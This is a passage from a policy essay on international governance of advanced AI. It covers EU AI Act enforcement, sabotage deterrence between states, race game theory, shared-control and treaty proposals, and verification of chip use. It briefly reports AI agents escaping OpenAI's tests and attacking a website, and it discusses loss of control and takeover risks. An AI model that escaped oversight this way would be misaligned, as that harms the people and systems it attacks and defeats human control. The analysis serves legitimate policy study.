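The law may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and lawyers have argued that the exemption applies because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could respond that developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that arise from development as well as from sale. That argument looks fairly strong for a company that already sells such models in Europe and uses related ones internally, but weaker for a model that the company never intends to sell. Under the Commission's guidance, internal use can also count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether using a model to build its successor would qualify.

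The other problem is that the EU AI Office is short of staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counts 38 people on the enforcement team, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general models by 2030. The office can get help from a panel of 60 independent scientists, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. It also has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best chance of hearing about a problem early, since a few dozen officials can't watch every training run.

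*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU under the act, so the disagreement may be partly about timing.

### States without leading laboratories

Most of the models that worry European officials come from companies whose researchers, computers and weights are in the United States. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, and usually requires foreign companies to appoint a representative there. European officials can therefore make American companies answer questions, but they can't stop a training run in Texas or inspect a data centre there without permission.

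The law gets most of its force from the threat of losing access to European customers. If a fifth of a company's sales came from the EU, losing them for a year would cost nearly seven times the maximum fine. But a company can also put pressure on the regulator by withholding products from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models there because the rules were too unpredictable. Washington might also retaliate. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

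Withdrawing a model protects Europeans from dangers that come from using it in Europe, such as bad medical advice, but does much less to prevent an attack from abroad. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in California could hack a hospital in Lyon even if nobody in France was allowed to buy the model. A recall would also leave existing copies of an open-weight model on European computers. The Commission's strongest legal power might therefore do little against the dangers most specific to AGI and mainly deprive Europeans of a useful product.

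States without leading laboratories also depend on decisions made elsewhere about who gets the best models. The Fable order cut off European users overnight, and the EU's cybersecurity agency could get access to Mythos only if Anthropic offered it, which Agence Europe reports it did. Britain has done better at testing because American companies want its AI Security Institute's expertise, but those companies could stop cooperating.

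The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives Europe control over an early stage of AI development. A European government could in theory slow down every frontier laboratory in the world by refusing to export these machines. But the machines contain American parts, European products also use the chips, and a refusal would start a serious trade conflict with the United States. Withholding the machines is better suited to supporting an international agreement than to enforcing the AI Act.

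### What European public AI would add

The EU also plans to build computing capacity. In 2025 the Commission proposed to raise €20 billion of public and private money for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. A site of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Europe could therefore have enough computing power to train a serious model. However, €20 billion is about a fortieth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend over the coming years.

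The plan is mainly to give companies and researchers access to these computers, without creating a single public laboratory to try to build AGI. The EU has funded public models on a much smaller scale. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for all the EU's official languages, started in 2025 with about €37 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every six hours in the third quarter of 2026. Some researchers have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. A "Transformative AI Strategy for Europe" was presented in November by one of its authors to the board where member states discuss the AI Act, according to Uuk.

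None of this would give the EU control over American laboratories, but its main benefit might be expertise, because officials could hire or consult people who had trained large models. It would also provide a fallback, since a European model that was a year behind would still be better for a hospital than an American one that Washington had switched off. The gigafactories would probably use mostly American chips. Washington could refuse to sell more of them, but it can't easily switch off chips that Europeans have already installed.

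If a public laboratory came close to the frontier, the Commission would have a conflict of interest, because it would be promoting a model that its own AI Office had to regulate. This seems unlikely to happen soon at the present level of spending.

### Comparison with the United States

The table applies the four conditions for reliable control. The American entries refer to the testing and access arrangements of 2026.

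| Condition | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows enough | Tests public chatbots, and can lean on any company for more | Can demand documents and test models, with about 40 specialists | Sees new models early when companies agree |
| Has legal authority | Very broad | Clear for models on its market, disputed for internal research | Strong over exports and contracts, unclear over releases at home |
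| Can act in time | Probably, especially in a crisis | Had sent only questions in its first four months | Yes, but clumsily, as with Fable 5 |
| Is accountable | To party leaders, hardly at all to courts or voters | Must hear the company, and a court can review fines | Courts can reverse decisions, often months later |

Each system is weak where another is strong. China can act quickly partly because nobody outside the party can stop it, so its speed would be a poor reason to copy its system. The European Commission has the graded, published powers that the US government lacked when it acted against Fable 5. But the EU has used only the mildest of them, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement. The United States has physical reach over most of the leading laboratories, which gives it the best opportunity to control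 AGI, but it has no settled law for doing so.

The Chinese, EU and American systems are all weakest on models that companies use only internally. China's registration rules do not cover these models, the EU's research exemption excludes them, and the American framework is voluntary. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way before the US government or the EU had a clear right to examine the model causing it. A Chinese company, however, would find it hard to refuse if officials asked to see its model.

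## How rival states respond, and proposals for shared control

If the US government could miss an intelligence explosion inside an American company, the Chinese government would be even less likely to notice it. Chinese officials would have to plan for the possibility that the company, or the government controlling it, was about to become unbeatable. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese laboratory. A state that takes control of AGI to make itself safer can therefore frighten its rivals into doing something dangerous.

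*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons for that fear. A state might lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger everyone. Or it might keep control and use the AI to find its rivals' nuclear submarines or build a defence against their missiles, so that they could no longer deter an attack. A promise of good intentions wouldn't reassure those rivals much, because the next leader might have different ones.

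### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. If every state knows this, none should think the attempt worthwhile. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

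The main danger sign is AI research that runs without people. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. To spot this early, a state would watch data centres from satellites and spy on the people who work in them. The paper suggests that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A state that was alarmed by what it found could respond in increasingly serious ways:

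1. Spy more closely on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly steal the weights, corrupt the training run or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack the data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. Attack those sites physically, for example with missiles.
5. Widen the conflict, or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat should work because data centres are very hard to protect from attack. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Spies inside it could still sabotage the work, and a rival could attack before it was finished.

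Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain this standoff. They propose that states tell one another which actions would provoke which response, and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited missile defences. The largest data centres should be built far from cities, they argue. States could also let inspectors in, so that a worried rival would not attack a data centre that only ran chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to give states time to set up such inspections, rather than to last for decades.

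Under this theory, AI companies' data centres would become military targets, and Beijing might not care whether a training run belonged to Google or the Pentagon. Even a government that did not seek dominance would need enough control over its companies to convince other states that no company was seeking it either.

### Whether the threat would work

Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate against a nuclear attack, which nobody can miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on noticing progress that happens inside computers. If AI made the rival's research ten times faster and the saboteur took three months to notice, decide and act, the rival would by then have made as much progress as it would in thirty months at today's pace. It might also have copied the finished model's weights to other sites, in which case destroying one data centre would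 achieve little.

Satellites and spies partly address this objection. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their weights against terrorists, and good security keeps out foreign intelligence services too. Their strategy needs companies to be secure enough to stop a criminal gang, but not so secure that a hostile state can't see what they are doing. That may be possible, since states are much better at spying than gangs are, but a government that followed Aschenbrenner's advice on secrecy would cut off the information that had been reassuring its rivals. Inspections would reassure them better, if states could agree on them.

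It is also unclear what should provoke an attack. The paper separates fully autonomous AI research from research in which AI helps, but companies will probably move from one to the other gradually. At Google DeepMind in September 2026, about 12 per cent of code changes needed no repeated human guidance. The paper's distinction does not settle whether 50 per cent would justify sabotage. A vague threshold might make states more cautious, because none of them would know how far it could safely go. It might also lead a frightened state to attack a project that was years from being dangerous.

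Escalation is the most serious problem. If a rival attacked a data centre in Texas, the United States, a nuclear power, might strike back. The paper proposes relying on cyberattacks, some of which would look like ordinary bugs. But a rival won't be deterred by attacks that it mistakes for bugs, and it might also mistake a bug for an attack. Mild sabotage may not deter a rival either. Suppose that each training run had a 70 per cent chance of being ruined. A project with three independent runs would still have a 66 per cent chance of completing at least one, and a state might accept those odds if it expected to win permanent dominance.

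The theory therefore makes a stronger case that a bid for dominance would be dangerous than that nobody would attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials who fear losing might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of the AI. By comparison, when physicists worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

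### Why winning the race might not be worth it

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that other states understand this and will act to survive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that racing is therefore a mistake.

If a rival knows that losing the race to AGI means being at the winner's mercy, it has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. It might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety. Keeping the project secret might also prevent an attack, but large data centres are hard to hide. If the rival's spies can steal the model's weights, the rival catches up and the leader gains nothing by racing.

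If the first state to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, it is also more likely to lose control of the AI. Other states could keep up if AI improved slowly, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. That would leave less time to work out how to control the AI, and an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the AI obeyed, whoever commanded it could use it to seize power at home, which might end democracy in the United States if it won the race.

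Many people think of this race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is, first for the United States and then for China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

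The US gets a higher payoff by racing whether China holds back (12 rather than 10) or races (1 rather than 0). China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because of the dangers the winner would face.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
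| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the US should hold back if it expects China to, and race only if it expects China to race. (The paper's own table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but the argument only works if it goes to the state that races alone.)

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to the US and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could give each side that much confidence in the other.

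The two tables differ only in whether racing alone is worth 12 or 2. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 20 and that war, loss of control or dictatorship is worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 12 if the winner has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding all three disasters, and 2 if it has a 10 per cent chance. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that chance is above 50 per cent. So people who disagree about whether this is a prisoner's dilemma may really disagree about how dangerous victory would be.

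Verification can make restraint rational even for people who think winning the race is fairly safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gets 12 if nobody notices, but only 1 if its rival notices in time and starts racing too. If the chance of being caught is above 18 per cent, the state does better to keep the agreement, as long as it expects its rival to do the same.

These low percentages depend heavily on how bad it is for a state to hold back alone. If the US rated that outcome at −50 instead of 0, the trust dilemma would require 86 per cent confidence that China would hold back too, not 11. Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that a race may also end in defeat or extinction, so the payoff for racing should fall as well, but a state that thought it was well ahead might not accept this.

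The optimism about inspections rests on the argument that a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to identify. Arms treaties tend to fail when weapons look like civilian products or when inspectors would learn too many other secrets. Ordinary AI has both problems, but on this argument a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that played no part in daily life. This was more convincing in 2024 than in 2026, when the companies closest to AGI use similar chips to serve a billion customers and to develop their next models, so there might be no separate project for an inspector to find.

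### Three ways to share control

A purely national project would leave other states to trust one government's promises. Three proposals try to give them stronger assurance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan for building AGI jointly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

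| | Forethought's project | Belfield's partnership | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others may join, including China | The US and democratic allies | The US and China first, then as many states as possible |
| Votes | US has 52 per cent, but needs others for major decisions | US decides after consulting allies | A council that starts with the US and China |
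| Weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | In US data centres; licensed bodies abroad may get copies | Existing models stay in use; large new training runs stop |
| Companies | Contractors, and shareholders without votes | Partners, investors and licensed sellers | May run current models but not train much better ones |

**The Intelsat model.** Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes modelling an international AGI project on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other countries owned shares and had a say. According to the paper, members began negotiating its permanent rules in 1969, and the rules took effect in 1973. Competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables led to its privatisation in 2001. An AGI project would be under much more strain,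 because a country that fell behind in AGI might be unable to defend itself, while one that fell behind in satellites still could.

The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but could join only later, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to take part. The project would hire one or more existing companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. That would bring AGI sooner, but the project would have a long enough lead to stop when it needed to.

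The United States could make most decisions alone. Releasing a model, or changing the values that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Without the second condition, the United States could end up able to make these decisions alone too. Companies may buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but get no votes. If they bought the full 23 per cent, America's 52 per cent would be just over two-thirds of the voting shares. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions only the two-thirds requirement, and allies would want the rule about founders in the treaty itself.

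The founders would also share custody of the weights, using a method called secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key that unlocks the weights is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. With a more complicated curve, it can take any six of nine holders to find the key.

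This protects weights in storage, but a computer normally has to unlock them to run the model. A government that seized the data centre while the model was running might get all of the weights. Forethought therefore wants half the computing capacity outside the United States, and switches that let every founder shut the data centres down. It acknowledges that the US government might refuse, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. That would be easier to accept, but it would leave the Americans with a working AGI on their half of the chips.

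Washington might join to share the cost and secure its chip supply, especially since the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says Forethought does not plan to continue most of this work. The plan's author has become more doubtful about it, partly because an intelligence explosion might be milder than expected and commercial pressure might lead companies to solve alignment. Bostrom's plan to sell shares worldwide would also give foreigners a stake, but in several private companies rather than one public project.

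Belfield compares the allied partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led programme in which allies share the cost of a warplane. The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow if that went well. Governments would not ban private companies from training frontier models, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. Companies could adapt and sell the models the partnership produced.

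Belfield ranks this plan against private companies and a national project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. Belfield reasons that allies and investors would ask questions, making a secret or reckless decision less likely. But they would have no vote, and their main protection, the threat to leave, would weaken once the AGI was running in American data centres. Allied governments might well want more than consultation after the Fable order cut off their citizens overnight.

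China would stay outside the partnership but could get redacted safety reports and perhaps inspections. Belfield thinks China would fear a surprise attack less, because the United States would struggle to organise one without an ally finding out. But the partnership is also supposed to keep the best chips from China and hold a clear lead, which would provoke an attack under the sabotage theory.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Someone trying to cheat with 16 hidden chips would need roughly two to five years to reach the banned level.

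Better AI methods would gradually make this limit less effective. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a permitted run could achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, a step they call controversial but necessary. Inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do this research, and encourage whistleblowers.

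This plan deals with other states' fear most directly, because nobody would have a superintelligence to be afraid of. It also requires the greatest sacrifices. The United States would give up its lead, companies would lose much of the growth that investors have paid for, and everyone would wait longer for better medicines. Governments would gain powers over research that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they think that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is far too high, and they admit that the political will does not exist. Forethought suggests a smaller step, in which the United States would pause for one month when AI crossed certain thresholds, while governments met to write treaties.

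### What each plan would need to check

| Plan | What somebody must find out | Means available |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Whether a rival is about to automate its research | Spies and satellites; reliable AI inspectors are still speculative |
| Forethought's project | Whether members secretly train models above 10²⁷ operations, or copy the weights | Large sites are visible; secret sharing protects stored weights, but running models are harder to protect |
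| Belfield's partnership | Whether licensed bodies copy or retrain the model, and whether there are secret training runs | Allies already protect shared secrets; checks on chip use are mostly proposals |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Where nearly all AI chips are, what they are doing, and what researchers are working on | Inspectors could visit known sites; remote checks are at an early stage |

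A chip's location is easier to verify than its use. Hendrycks and colleagues propose checking location by timing a chip's replies to signals sent from known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. This would show that the chip had not left the country, but an owner could refuse to install the software, and the check would not show whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions.

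Belfield describes a way for auditors to check for secret training without reading anyone's data. They send random puzzles to chips, and a chip that responds late may be running work its owner has not declared. For now, Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. That is technically simple, but the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

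A possible solution is to have an AI inspect the code on site and report only whether the owner is keeping the agreement, so that no foreign official sees any secrets. But both governments would have to trust the AI, and neither would want to rely on one that the other had built. A simple, older model that both had examined might be more acceptable than a newer, more capable one.

Counting chips would also miss some of what rivals fear most. A company could run a permitted model on permitted chips to do research, without starting a training run large enough to report. To detect this, inspectors would need to see how companies use AI internally, which even the companies' own governments mostly cannot demand.

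### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments talked about AI several times in 2026 but have announced nothing like these inspections. After Trump visited Beijing in May, both sides spoke of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the two sides meant different things by the term. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful and thought the visit had brought AI into a more practical dialogue.

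On a visit to Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards for AI while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Axios reported that they had also agreed to a regular "super intelligence" dialogue.

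The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July attacked an American website. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an act of war, and a quick explanation through the channel could have prevented retaliation. But a channel works only if the government using it knows what its own companies' models have done and the other government believes its explanation.

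Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement as in September. Trump did say they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

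This agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The wording matters because an officer who approves 120 targets an hour is involved in every decision but has only 30 seconds for each. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it. A spoken promise is easier to make than a written one, but it is easier to abandon because neither side can point to a sentence that the other has broken.

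Even a written version would cover only how armies use AI. It would not stop either country from training a superintelligence, so it would do little to ease the fear behind the sabotage theory.

### The dispute over distillation

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A developer might collect an American model's answers to millions of questions and train its own model to imitate them, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers itself.

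Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American account makes US restrictions look more effective and the other makes Chinese engineers look more skilful.

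If the American official is right, a company can keep its lead by using its best model only for its own research and not selling it. Foreign governments would then know less about what the model could do and have more reason to fear it. Distillation would also complicate a treaty, since a developer could use a permitted training run to copy some of the abilities of a model that had taken far more computing to build. Inspectors would have to check where the training data came from as well as how many chips were used.
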